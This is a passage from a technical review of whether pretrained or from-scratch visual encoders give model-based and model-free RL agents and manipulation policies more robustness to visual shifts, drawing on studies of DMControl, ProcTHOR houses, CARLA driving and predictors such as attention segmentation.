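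An encoder trained from scratch can learn to preserve the angle because it receives gradients from the reward error, but a frozen encoder can't. A result from imitation learning suggests how much detail frozen features may be missing. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a probe for action-relevant detail reached an R² of 0.24 on frozen DINOv2 features and 0.81 after fine-tuning.

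*VIGOR* describes another possible weakness of model-based agents. A new background pushes zₜ away from the values it had in training, and the dynamics model carries that error into each later prediction. If each step multiplies the error by a factor L, an initial error ε can grow to Lʰε after h steps. With L = 1.2, the error grows about 1.7-fold after three steps and about 15-fold after fifteen. The argument applies most directly to planners like TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 generates its long imagined sequences only during training, although its recurrent state can still carry old errors forward at test time.

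The scores in *VIGOR*, however, show little penalty for model-based agents. Across six DMControl tasks and seven kinds of visual change not seen in training, the average return was 599 for TD-MPC2 and 635 for DreamerV3, both model-based, and 626 for the model-free DrQ-v2. On four robot-arm tasks, the returns were 40, 64 and 41, respectively. Compounding errors may well occur, but they did not leave ordinary model-based agents clearly behind a comparable model-free one.

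### Training from scratch wins when the changes are familiar

Schneider and colleagues used ten tasks: five from DMControl, four with a robot arm in the ManiSkill2 simulator, and one in Miniworld, where an agent picks up objects in simple 3D rooms. For each task, they trained on 80% of the possible variations and held out the other 20% for testing. The DMControl tasks varied the background colours and the sizes of the simulated bodies, which changed by up to 30% in either direction. The Miniworld task varied the colours of the objects. Two of the arm tasks varied the size and colour of objects (and in one case their shape), and the other two varied which objects appeared and where.

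They tested eight published encoders or encoder families, including CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VIP and VC-1, as well as their own autoencoders. They trained six DreamerV3 agents per encoder and task in DMControl and ManiSkill2, and four in Miniworld. They also ran TD-MPC2 on DMControl with fewer encoders.

Agents with encoders trained from scratch outperformed those with pretrained encoders in most cases, in both the training variations and the held-out ones. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder to do reasonably well across the domains. Pretraining also didn't make learning faster, which was perhaps more surprising, since saving data is a main reason to use a pretrained encoder.

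The agents had already seen these kinds of shift in training, which discouraged them from relying on any one colour. Many of the changes are also not distractors, because they affect what the agent has to do. A bigger cube needs a wider grip, and an object in a new position needs a different movement. The held-out scores therefore measure both robustness to changes in appearance and the ability to handle slightly different physical situations. A frozen encoder that represents size or position poorly will score lower even if its features ignore colour perfectly.

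The autoencoders are the most informative part of the comparison because Schneider and colleagues trained them on images from the tasks themselves, then froze them. Agents that used them still did worse than agents with encoders trained from scratch, and a gap between photographs and simulation can't explain that. The result suggests that freezing itself hurts performance in these tasks, though the problem might also be specific to the autoencoders' pixel loss.

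### Does missing reward information explain the result?

To find out what went wrong, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on another DMControl task, Pendulum Swingup, and used 200 recorded trajectories to measure each world model's errors in predicting rewards and dynamics. They then correlated these errors with the agents' average performance in the held-out conditions of the main experiment. The correlation was −0.66 for reward error (p = 0.004) and only −0.22 for dynamics error (p = 0.4). Models with pretrained encoders predicted the next latent state about as well as models trained from scratch, but tended to predict rewards worse.

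Schneider and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders may lack the information a reward model needs, because these encoders are trained without reward. Two-dimensional plots of the latent states support this conclusion, since high-reward and low-reward states were better separated in agents trained from scratch than in agents with pretrained encoders.

The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The p-values imply only about 17 data points, which gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.87 to −0.26 for the reward correlation and −0.63 to 0.29 for the dynamics correlation. These intervals overlap considerably. The errors also come from a single task that wasn't among the ten. One encoder, trained for a form of image segmentation, performed poorly despite its low reward error.

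Dynamics error can also mislead because each agent predicts its own latent state. An encoder that discards the pendulum would give the agent a latent state that hardly changes and is very easy to predict. A low dynamics error can therefore come from good predictions or from features that leave out what is hard to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in models that predict features, where a static background contributes almost nothing to the prediction loss, so the loss can be small even when the latent state consists largely of background. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) warns that accurate prediction in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for long-range planning.

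Toso and colleagues also tested DINO-WM, a world model that learns to predict frozen DINOv2 features without using any reward and plans towards a goal. Its performance in PointMaze, a simple navigation task, degraded substantially when the background changed at test time. Reward information can't be the problem here, so the likelier fault is that the features contain too much information. For DINOv2 and two other encoders, the direction in which the features of a maze image varied most mainly encoded the background and the layout.

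Their remedy leaves the encoder frozen and trains a second, smaller one on top of it. For two latent states w and w′ from different recordings, training pushes the distance between them towards

γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

where T is the learned dynamics model and γ is a constant below 1. States that lead to similar futures end up close together, whatever the background looks like. The resulting latent state was up to ten times smaller than DINO-WM's and held up better under changed backgrounds and moving distractors. So a frozen encoder can fail a model-based agent by leaving out what determines the reward, or by passing on a background that the dynamics model then treats as part of the state. The remedy works only for the second problem, because no layer on top can restore what the encoder removed.

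### A new table and bad weather

Jones and colleagues set out to test agents on changes that were absent from their training. They compared DreamerV3's usual convolutional network, trained from scratch, with DINOv2 and CLIP, each frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned. They replaced that network and left the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged, including the layer that projects the features into the latent state.

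Their first task copied the design of Schneider and colleagues. A simulated arm with a camera on its wrist had to pick up a household object and carry it to a marked position. In the easy test, the objects came from the 20% held out from training and lay in a ring around the area used in training. The hard test kept these changes and replaced the light wooden table with a dark one.

The from-scratch agents had the best average return in training and in the easy test, where returns fell by an average of only 4.7% across all models. The order reversed with the dark table, where the from-scratch agents lost 106% of their normalised return, slightly worse than random behaviour, and tended to turn the camera away from the table. Agents with partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28%. Agents with frozen encoders also kept a high return, while those with fully fine-tuned encoders failed much as the from-scratch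 agents did.

The second task was motorway driving in the CARLA simulator, among 40 other cars. The agents trained in clear, mostly sunny conditions.

| Drop in normalised return | From scratch | Pretrained encoder with the smallest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Table task, dark table with new objects and positions | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Driving, weaker weather changes | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
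| Driving, stronger weather changes | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

The stronger weather includes darkness, heavy rain and fog, which can hide other cars, so part of the 33% may reflect missing information that no encoder could recover. The weaker setting also has rain and fog, but it is the better measure of robustness to changes in appearance.

Jones and colleagues trained only three agents for each type of encoder. With two groups of three, an exact permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however large the gap. The from-scratch agents' drop in performance is so large, and so similar in two very different tasks, that chance is an unlikely explanation. The ranking among the pretrained encoders is much less certain. The table shows only the pretrained encoder with the smallest drop, which makes pretraining look a little better than it would on average.

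The driving results also show that an accurate world model does not guarantee robustness. The from-scratch agents had the lowest image-reconstruction loss during training, but this did not help them when the weather changed.

### One change at a time

Srivastava and colleagues had more control over what changed between environments. They chose five simulated houses from ProcTHOR, a large collection of procedurally generated interiors. In each house, an agent had to find one fixed object (a bed, a fridge or a television) and get within 1.5 metres of it with the object in view. The researchers made copies of each house with the same floor plan, object positions and goal location, and tested every agent from the same 25 starting poses, none of which it had trained on. They checked in the simulator that the reachable floor area had stayed the same.

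Each copy changed one thing: the materials of walls, floors and ceilings, the lighting, the sky, the look of the goal object, the look of the other objects, or the amount of clutter. None of these varied in training, so every change was new to the agents. The researchers trained eight types of agent with five random seeds in each house, for a total of 200 agents.

The table gives success rates for seven types. I-JEPA is an encoder trained to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. The augmented PPO agents trained with random changes in colour and brightness. The column for a new goal object covers only the four houses that had a suitable replacement object.

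| Agent | Training house | New surfaces only | New goal object only | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 94% | 59% | 58% | 29% |
| PPO, from scratch, augmented | 93% | 59% | 78% | 34% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 47% | 87% | 25% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 53% | 82% | 37% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 72% | 90% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 99% | 75% | 98% | 51% |
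| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 89% | 98% | 83% |

PPO scores hardly varied across three evaluations in the fully changed houses. PPO with MAE scored 25% or 26%, while TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 ranged from 80% to 83%.

DINOv2 helped the model-free and model-based agents by similar amounts, raising success in the changed houses by 37 points for PPO and 32 for TD-MPC2. It did not reduce TD-MPC2's success in the training house. DINOv2's features may lack some reward information for a swinging pendulum, but they were evidently good enough for this task, where the reward depends mainly on the distance to a large piece of furniture.

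DreamerV3, the eighth type, did better than might be expected without pretraining. Its success fell from 77% to 67%, which left it level with PPO on DINOv2 features. The starting figure is low because five of its 25 runs never learned the training house. TD-MPC2 from scratch also did clearly better than PPO from scratch in the changed houses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that model-based agents are especially fragile. However, the algorithms differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the world model.

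New surfaces reduced success far more than any other change. Averaged over all eight types of agent, success fell from 94% to 66% when only the surfaces changed. It was 89% with a new sky, 90% when the other objects looked different, 92% with new lighting and 94% with extra clutter. Walls and floors fill most of the view, and they may also help an agent work out where it is in a house it has practically memorised. An agent that uses the wallpaper as a landmark will get lost when it changes.

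In the goal-object test, PPO's success fell from 94% to 58% when only the goal object changed, while new lighting barely reduced it. Yet a new bed of the same size changes few pixels and shifts the image's overall colours far less than new lighting does. PPO had only been rewarded for reaching one particular bed, so nothing in its training distinguished beds in general from that one. All the frozen encoders reduced this problem, including MAE, which didn't improve robustness to new surfaces. TD-MPC2 trained from scratch was barely affected, so pretraining isn't the only way to avoid the problem.

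The losses from individual changes poorly predict the loss when the changes are combined. PPO's individual losses add up to 94 percentage points, but it lost 64 when all the changes were made together. For TD-MPC2 from scratch, the individual losses add up to 34 points, but the combined loss was 45.

The results also vary widely between houses. In one, no type of agent exceeded 50% once everything had changed, and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 fell from 100% to between 38% and 50%. In another, TD-MPC2 trained from scratch still reached 92%, which left little room for DINOv2 to improve the result. Each house has only one set of replacement surfaces, so it isn't possible to tell whether the difficulty came from the house or from the new surfaces.

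### Are familiar and unfamiliar changes the answer?

Jones and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the kind of shift. Their own table task supports this better than any comparison between papers can, because they tested the same trained agents in the easy and the hard scene and deliberately changed only the table. The algorithm, simulator and amount of training stayed the same. The from-scratch agents were ahead in one scene and at the bottom in the other.

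The comparison doesn't separate familiarity from the type of change. The easy test altered objects and positions, and the hard one added a texture. A from-scratch network might handle new positions well and new textures badly even if both had varied in training. Jones and colleagues suggest that new positions may be easy because a convolutional network responds to an object in much the same way wherever it is in the image. But that can't explain Schneider and colleagues' DMControl results, where the held-out changes were colours and sizes and the from-scratch agents still did better. Taken together, the studies favour familiarity as the explanation. A direct test would be to train one set of agents on twenty table textures and another on a single texture, then test both on the same new texture.

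*VIGOR* comes close to such a test, but without a pretrained encoder. To add variety to TD-MPC2's training, it blends unrelated pictures into half of the images in each batch. It also trains the dynamics model to predict the same future from the blended images as from the clean ones, and adds a loss term that keeps the encoder's output stable. This raised the average return from 599 to 778 on DMControl and from 40 to 132 on the robot-arm tasks. Applying strong augmentation to the whole batch gave only 48% of the full method's performance on DMControl, so the gain doesn't come from the pictures alone. The result suggests that training on the task can provide much of the robustness that from-scratch agents lack under unfamiliar shifts. *VIGOR* doesn't compare its method with a pretrained encoder, so it is unknown which would do better, or whether their benefits would add up.

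Unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict failure either. Srivastava and colleagues never varied clutter or lighting in their training houses, yet changing them did very little harm. To cause failure, a change has to be new and also affect something the agent relies on. Consistent with this, DINOv2 raised TD-MPC2's success rate by 14 points with new surfaces but not at all with clutter, where the from-scratch agents already succeeded 99% of the time.

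### Would more realistic images change the result?

The real-to-sim gap may also explain the conflict, and Hansen and colleagues suspected it in their own results. The houses and the driving scenes look more like web photographs than DMControl does. In the driving task, fine-tuned DINOv2 did better than training from scratch even in clear weather, which didn't happen in the table task.

Two findings count against realism as the main cause. In the table task, the order reversed between two scenes from the same simulator, and a dark wooden table is no more realistic than a light one. The autoencoders of Schneider and colleagues were trained on images from the tasks they were tested on, but still did worse than training from scratch. Realism may well affect how much pretraining helps, but measuring that would require making the same change in a plain and a realistic version of one scene, which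 none of these studies did.

### The layers on top of the features

Srivastava and colleagues list a third possibility, that the single linear layer Schneider and colleagues used may be too simple to extract what the agent needs. Their own TD-MPC2 agents passed the DINOv2 features through a deeper network.

Differences in the projection layer seem unlikely to explain the conflict. Schneider and colleagues compared a linear layer with a deeper network in an appendix and found negligible differences, but they tested only a few environments, using DreamerV3 and with VC-1 as the only pretrained encoder. Jones and colleagues found large benefits while keeping DreamerV3's existing projection layer.

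The form of the features also differed. Schneider and colleagues gave the agent one vector per image. Jones and colleagues gave theirs all 256 patch vectors from DINOv2, which preserve more spatial detail. But they used a single vector for CLIP, and the frozen and partly fine-tuned CLIP agents also kept a high return on the dark table. Srivastava and colleagues averaged DINOv2's patch vectors into one and still saw a clear gain. A model-based agent can therefore benefit from pretrained features even when it receives only one vector per image.

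Taking features from an earlier layer didn't help here, although it had helped PIE-G a lot. Schneider and colleagues got about the same results with the first two thirds of VC-1's layers as with the full network, and much worse results with only the first third. The technique may work for PIE-G's convolutional network but not for a transformer like VC-1.

The two studies also differ in the decoder's target, which has received less attention. The decoder in Schneider and colleagues' DreamerV3 agents reconstructed the frozen features, while the one in Jones and colleagues' agents reconstructed the image. Reconstructing the image pushes the latent state to preserve visible details as far as the features allow, including some that are relevant to the reward. This might explain part of the gap between the two studies in the training scenes, but it can't explain why the order reversed on the dark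 table, since all of Jones and colleagues' agents reconstructed the image.

### What the comparisons can isolate

The firmest results come from testing one agent in two scenes. Srivastava and colleagues' agent fails more often after they repaint a house. Its weights and starting poses stay the same, so the new paint is the cause. Jones and colleagues' comparison of two table scenes supports the same kind of inference about the table.

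Comparisons between agents are much more confounded. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 receives features from one frame at a higher resolution, while TD-MPC2 from scratch receives three frames at 64 × 64 pixels. Under every change except clutter, the DINOv2 version kept about 30 percentage points more of its original success (p < 0.0001), but this difference reflects the combined effect of encoder, resolution and frame history. PPO and TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 features differ in both their learning algorithm and the size of the network they train, so their 17-point gap in the fully changed houses doesn't measure the value of planning.

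Srivastava and colleagues identify only two pairs of agents that differ in a single respect, and both comparisons were inconclusive. The first pair is PPO with and without augmentation. In the changed houses without clutter, augmentation added 20 points after 150,000 training steps, but after 300,000 steps the advantage was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The second pair is I-JEPA and MAE, which share a network architecture but differ in pretraining objective. I-JEPA kept about 14 points more of its original success, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

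The effect of pretraining is also hard to separate from that of architecture. Jones and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 5 million parameters, trained on 128-pixel-wide images, with pretrained transformers that had 21 and 88 million parameters and used 224-pixel-wide images. Full fine-tuning offers a partial control, because those agents used the same transformers and resolution but still failed on the dark table. Size and resolution are therefore not enough for robustness, and something in the pretrained weights has to remain intact during training on the task. Measuring the contribution of pretraining would require training the same transformer from random weights, which none of the three studies did.

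## Which pretrained encoders give the most robust policies?

Most of the comparisons so far set one or two pretrained encoders against training from scratch, so they give an engineer little help in choosing among the dozens of pretrained encoders available. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 of them in imitation learning. They questioned the assumption, behind much robotics work at the time, that video of people handling objects is the best training material for a robot's encoder. Such video shows hands, tools and cluttered rooms, often from a viewpoint much like a robot's, whereas a typical ImageNet photograph shows one object in the middle of the frame.

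### Fifteen frozen encoders on ten tasks

Five of the tasks are in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm might open a microwave or turn a knob. The other five are tabletop tasks from Meta-World, such as hammering a nail or fitting a ring onto a peg. A small policy head learned each task by behaviour cloning from only 10 demonstrations, using the frozen features and the arm's joint readings. Training with three random seeds and two camera angles per task produced 60 policies per encoder.

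Burns and colleagues then tested each policy, without further training, in its original scene and under ten visual shifts. They changed the lighting or the textures of objects and surroundings, or added one, three or nine household objects. The demonstrations contained none of these changes.

Four of the encoders came from robotics: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. In the original scenes, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard vision encoders. They lost that lead under the shifts, where the best of the four ranked seventh out of 15. A DINO encoder trained only on ImageNet beat R3M, VIP and MVP under every kind of shift except added objects in Meta-World. Even an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet classification did better than R3M and MVP. The smaller version of MVP fell from 39.86% success in the original scenes to 6.63% under the shifts, a relative drop of 83%.

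These results show which published encoders did better but not why, because the encoders differ in many ways, including architecture. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them, took six of the top seven places, while R3M and VIP are both ResNets. Burns and colleagues tested three pairs of a ResNet and a transformer of similar size, each pair trained on the same data. The transformer was much more robust with DINO and with supervised classification, and about equally robust with MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo. In the supervised pair, however, the transformer also learned from the outputs of a larger network, so the two differ in more than architecture.

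The encoders also differ in how their training images are augmented. DINO and MoCo v3 train on images with altered colours and blur, R3M and VIP train on random crops alone, and MVP uses no augmentation, according to Burns and colleagues' list. They conclude that the choice of augmentations matters more than whether an encoder trains with labels. That agrees with what Hansen and colleagues suspected about colour jitter, but augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised ImageNet transformer trained with only crops and flips and still beat R3M and MVP.

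More training data didn't reliably help either. R3M and VIP trained on over three times as many images as the ImageNet encoders. DINOv2 trained on far more images than any of these, but its small version did worse than the original DINO, both in the original scenes and under the shifts. The studies in which DINOv2 made navigation and driving agents more robust don't contradict this result, because they didn't test the original DINO.

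### Predicting robustness from an attention map

Testing one encoder this way requires training 60 policies and running each in 11 settings. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a measurement of the encoder alone that would predict the result.

The one that worked best uses the attention of a vision transformer. Besides its patches, the network keeps a summary vector, which collects information from the patches at every layer. Attention weights set how much each patch contributes. Laid out over the image, the weights of the last layer form the map in which emergent segmentation appears. To score it, one turns the map into a yes-or-no mask A and compares it with a hand-drawn mask B of the object. The Jaccard index is

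J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a mug covers 50 patches of an image and the attention mask covers 60, 40 of which are on the mug. Together they cover 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 patches, so J = 40/70 ≈ 0.57. If the attention instead spreads over 150 patches that include the whole mug, J = 50/150 ≈ 0.33. Attention that covers the whole image therefore gets a low J, even though it includes all of the object.

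Burns and colleagues averaged the attention maps of the last layer and scored them on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. Computing the score requires no robot images, so it can be done before collecting demonstrations. Across the ten transformers, the score correlated strongly with success under the shifts, both in a linear fit and in rank order.

The three other candidates predicted robustness less well. Encoders whose policies succeeded more often in the original scenes generally also did better under the shifts, with exceptions such as the small MVP. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen features, predicted robustness poorly among transformers. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different categories. It had little relation to robustness among transformers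 but a strong one among ResNets.

The ResNet result is based on only three networks, because measuring shape bias requires an ImageNet classifier and Burns and colleagues had none for R3M or VIP. Missing classifiers also make the comparison between predictors somewhat unfair. They could score only seven transformers on ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, but scored all ten on segmentation. The other three are the two MVPs and a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, all of which learned by masked reconstruction. If these three have both poor segmentation and poor robustness, they strengthen the segmentation correlation without affecting the others. Comparing all the predictors on the same seven encoders would show how much of segmentation's advantage remains.

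Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* that masked reconstruction gives a masked autoencoder's summary vector no training signal, so results that depend on this vector are rather arbitrary. MVP, a masked autoencoder, may have a low Jaccard index partly because its summary vector is untrained, even if its patch features represent objects well. The untrained vector would also handicap a policy that acts on it, so part of the correlation would come from how the features are passed to the policy rather than from what the encoder has learned.

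Burns and colleagues tested the objection that encoders that attend to objects might also attend to irrelevant ones. As the number of added objects rose from one to nine, the transformers with the highest Jaccard index kept the highest success rates. The paper's attention maps suggest that MVP goes wrong because its attention moves to an added sugar box. In an example on the project page for *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, a policy using MoCo v3 succeeded under six of ten shifts and one using MVP succeeded under three.

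This doesn't show that good segmentation causes robustness, since both could result from the same training choices, such as strong augmentation. The finding is still useful for shortlisting encoders, which doesn't require a causal explanation.

### A screwdriver on a real robot

The real-robot test compared only two encoders of the same size, MoCo v3 and MVP. The policies learned from 50 demonstrations how to pick up a screwdriver with ALOHA, a two-armed robot with four cameras. The policy with MoCo v3 succeeded in 40% of attempts, and the policy with MVP succeeded in none.

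In ten attempts each, one policy succeeded four times and the other never did. A two-sided exact test gives p ≈ 0.09, so even the difference between the two policies is uncertain. The test scene also had the screwdriver in a new position and light from a new direction. According to Burns and colleagues, the MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo v3 policy located it reliably but often missed the right grasp point. The MVP policy's failure could be due to the new light, or just as easily to a position the demonstrations didn't cover. Success rates in the original scene would help separate robustness from general skill, but the comparison covers only the test scene.

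The check also used the encoders differently from the simulations. It initialized the robot's encoder with pretrained weights, which may have kept changing during training. It also compared only two encoders, which is too few to confirm a correlation. MoCo v3 has better segmentation than MVP, but it also has a different objective, different data and much stronger augmentation. The result agrees with the simulations but adds little support for their findings.

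### Why fine-tuned encoders change the question

Jones and colleagues repeated the correlation analysis on their model-based agents and got a different answer about ImageNet accuracy.

| Correlation with return under the hardest shift | Driving | Table task |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (Jaccard index) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Return in the training scenes | −0.22 | −0.50 |

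Segmentation performance also predicts robustness in Jones and colleagues' study, but ImageNet accuracy predicts it at least as well. This is probably because Burns and colleagues compared different encoders, all frozen, whereas Jones and colleagues compared only DINOv2 and CLIP at three degrees of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning ruined both encoders' ImageNet accuracy, and the agents that used these fully fine-tuned encoders also failed under the hardest shifts.

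When fine-tuning damages an encoder, most of what it learned in pretraining deteriorates together, including its segmentation, ImageNet accuracy and robustness. Almost any ability the encoder had at the start would then correlate with robustness, even one unrelated to control. Jones and colleagues therefore treat segmentation and ImageNet accuracy as measures of forgetting. Their correlations help an engineer decide whether fine-tuning has gone too far, but they don't show that an engineer should start with the encoder that has the best ImageNet accuracy.

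The negative correlations in the last row fit this explanation. Fully fine-tuned encoders tended to do well in the training scenes, because they had adapted to them, and badly after a shift. The relation isn't perfect, though. Partly fine-tuned encoders had worse segmentation and ImageNet accuracy than frozen ones, but in three of four cases their agents got higher returns under the hardest shift.

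These coefficients are also very imprecise because they come from only six data points (two encoders in three versions each). With six points, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.92 doesn't show whether segmentation or ImageNet accuracy is the better predictor. The frozen encoders allow only one comparison, between DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 had the higher Jaccard index (0.42 against 0.34), and agents with frozen DINOv2 did better.

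### Does the data matter more than the objective?

The encoders in these studies differ in their training data and objectives. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) kept the objective fixed and varied the data. They trained the same masked autoencoder separately on a million images from each of five sources: ImageNet, Ego4D, Kinetics (YouTube clips of many human actions), 100 Days of Hands (YouTube videos of people handling household objects) and RoboNet (robots interacting at random with objects in a bin).

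Dasari and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to stack blocks, pour almonds into a bowl and load a toaster, using 50 demonstrations of each task. They fine-tuned the encoder along with the policy head, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for frozen encoders. They repeated the real-robot tests with a ResNet trained by SimCLR, a contrastive method similar to MoCo. The table gives average success rates.

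| Pretraining images | Simulation, masked autoencoder | Real robot, masked autoencoder | Real robot, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% | 41% | 32% |
| Kinetics | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 100 Days of Hands | 67% | 38% | 44% |
| Ego4D | 74% | 28% | 25% |
| RoboNet | 65% | 30% | 21% |

Each real-robot average comes from 50 attempts and has a standard error of about seven points, so most differences between two rows could be due to chance. The gap between the first three datasets and the last two is more convincing because it appears with both objectives. The first three average 41% with the masked autoencoder and 36% with SimCLR, while the last two average 29% and 23%. Published encoders trained mainly on Ego4D or similar video did no better. VC-1 reached 33% and MVP 25%, although both were trained on more than twice as many images.

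The variety of the pretraining data may matter more than whether it consists of photographs or human video. Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands are human video, but like ImageNet they were selected for variety. Ego4D consists of long recordings in which neighbouring frames look alike and many objects rarely appear. Dasari and colleagues tested variety directly with two sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs, one covering 1,000 categories and the other 500. The set with 1,000 categories gave better results in pouring (32% against 16%) and toasting (32% against 25%), and the same result in stacking. This is only weak evidence that variety helps, because there were just 15 attempts at pouring and 10 at toasting.

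Whether adding images helped depended on their source. A million images drawn evenly from the five sources gave 41% on the real robot, and doubling that mixture left the result at 41%. Adding a million frames from 100 Days of Hands instead raised it to 60%, while adding a million from Ego4D lowered it to 36%.

These tests show little about visual distractors. The cups, bowls and objects for the toaster were new to the robot, and their positions changed, but the researchers did not vary the lighting or the background. The results are better evidence about how policies generalize to new objects and positions when all the encoders have adapted to the robot's own camera images.

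Wen and colleagues varied both the pretraining data and the objective. They took 241,000 images from each of four sources: ImageNet, Ego4D, captioned web pictures and COCO, whose everyday scenes usually contain several objects. They used these images to train masked autoencoders, DINO, iBOT (which extends DINO with a loss on hidden patches) and two other methods, all with the same transformer architecture. They then froze the encoders and trained policies on 13 FrankaKitchen and Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. A trainable layer combined the patch features so that masked autoencoders, whose pretraining leaves the summary vector untrained, weren't at a disadvantage.

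DINO and iBOT generally did best, mostly when trained on ImageNet, but did much worse when trained on COCO scenes. Masked autoencoders were only moderately good, even when trained on Ego4D. With more than a million training images, however, DINO and iBOT got worse at manipulation while masked autoencoders improved. Wen and colleagues suspect that DINO and iBOT learn too much invariance from large datasets and lose details that a robot needs for grasping. DINOv2's results could fit this explanation, since it scored 64.0% in FrankaKitchen but only 38.8% in Meta-World, where VC-1 scored 73.3%.

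Pretraining on Ego4D worked much better with an objective designed for scenes with many objects. Wen and colleagues' own method, SlotMIM, groups patches into object-like parts and applies contrastive learning to the parts. After training on 1.28 million Ego4D frames, it reached 86.0% in FrankaKitchen and 84.2% in Meta-World, well ahead of VC-1 and MVP, which had trained on about four times as many images. The weak results of other Ego4D encoders, including R3M in the PIE-G experiments, may therefore be due more to the objective than to the footage. The value of a dataset depends on how the encoder learns from it, so neither the data nor the objective matters more in general.

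Wen and colleagues ran their manipulation tests only in simulation and in scenes like those of training, so these scores measure skill, not robustness. Dasari and colleagues found simulation a poor guide to the choice of dataset. Among the masked autoencoders in the table, the Ego4D model ranks first in simulation and last on the real robot. Across all their models, simulated success explained 32% of the variance in real success. They overstate this result by calling the two almost entirely uncorrelated, since 32% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Still, a ranking from simulation, including that of Burns and colleagues, may change on a real robot.

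### What predicts success in unchanged scenes

Segmentation also predicted success in Wen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.72. But better segmentation did not always bring more success among the four versions of SlotMIM they trained on COCO, which differed mainly in how finely the network divides an image. The version with the highest Jaccard index (43.9 on a scale of 100) succeeded in 74.8% of attempts. A version with more categories for its patches scored 42.8 and succeeded in 78.4%, and another that divided images more finely scored 40.8 and succeeded in 76.8%. Evidently, the first version was not limited by how well it outlined whole objects. A robot opening a drawer has to find the handle, and an outline of the entire drawer doesn't help much with that.

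Chen, Pang and Stadie (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Thoughts and Lessons on Using Visual Foundation Models for Manipulation*, which compares 11 encoders on 21 manipulation tasks. The encoders whose features were best for reconstructing edges and predicting keypoints (distinctive points on an object) also gave the highest success rates, presumably because edges and keypoints specify where things are. This correlation doesn't show how well the policies would perform if the scene's appearance changed, for example with a new tablecloth.

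Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) did the most systematic work on predictors in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. A simulator provides the full state of each scene, so for each of nine encoders they trained linear layers to predict that state from the features: the position, orientation, size and material of each object, the robot's joint angles and gripper position, and the type of lighting. They rescaled the scores for each property so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, and then averaged them.

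They compared this average with the success of policies trained on the same frozen encoders, using 50 demonstrations per task and four sets of simulated tasks. Two of the sets came from SimplerEnv, one for each of two robots.

| Predictor | Meta-World | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
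| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |

State prediction was the only predictor with a clear positive correlation in every set of tasks. In a small real-world test, five encoders' state-prediction scores from simulation also matched their success on a physical arm. Results from a single set of tasks can be misleading, as shape bias had a correlation of −0.91 in one set and 0.63 in another.

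The segmentation row doesn't necessarily refute Burns and colleagues, because the two studies measured different relationships. Burns and colleagues correlated segmentation with success after unfamiliar visual shifts, and only among vision transformers. Dong and colleagues correlated it with policy success in general, and their nine encoders included ResNets and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They describe only one environment, the realistic household scenes of RoboCasa, as having a significant shift between training and test. Segmentation predicted success best there, which they attribute to the task's need for precise object localization. With nine encoders, a correlation of 0.53 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so it doesn't firmly support either account.

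State prediction may even be an unreliable guide to robustness. Encoders score higher if they reveal the lighting and the materials of objects, but ignoring both could make a policy more robust. Testing how well the state score predicts a policy's loss of performance under new lighting or textures would require an experiment like Burns and colleagues' that also measured state prediction.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that no single encoder is best. In Meta-World, which has cartoonish graphics, ImageNet encoders were dependable, while CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly. In RoboCasa, DINO and DINOv2 were strong. In SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups, R3M did well. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on real robot images, but that can't be right, because R3M was pretrained on video of people. Still, its result in SimplerEnv is a reason not to rule out human-video encoders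 based on their results in a simulated kitchen.

### Newer encoders: corrupted images, new lighting and added objects

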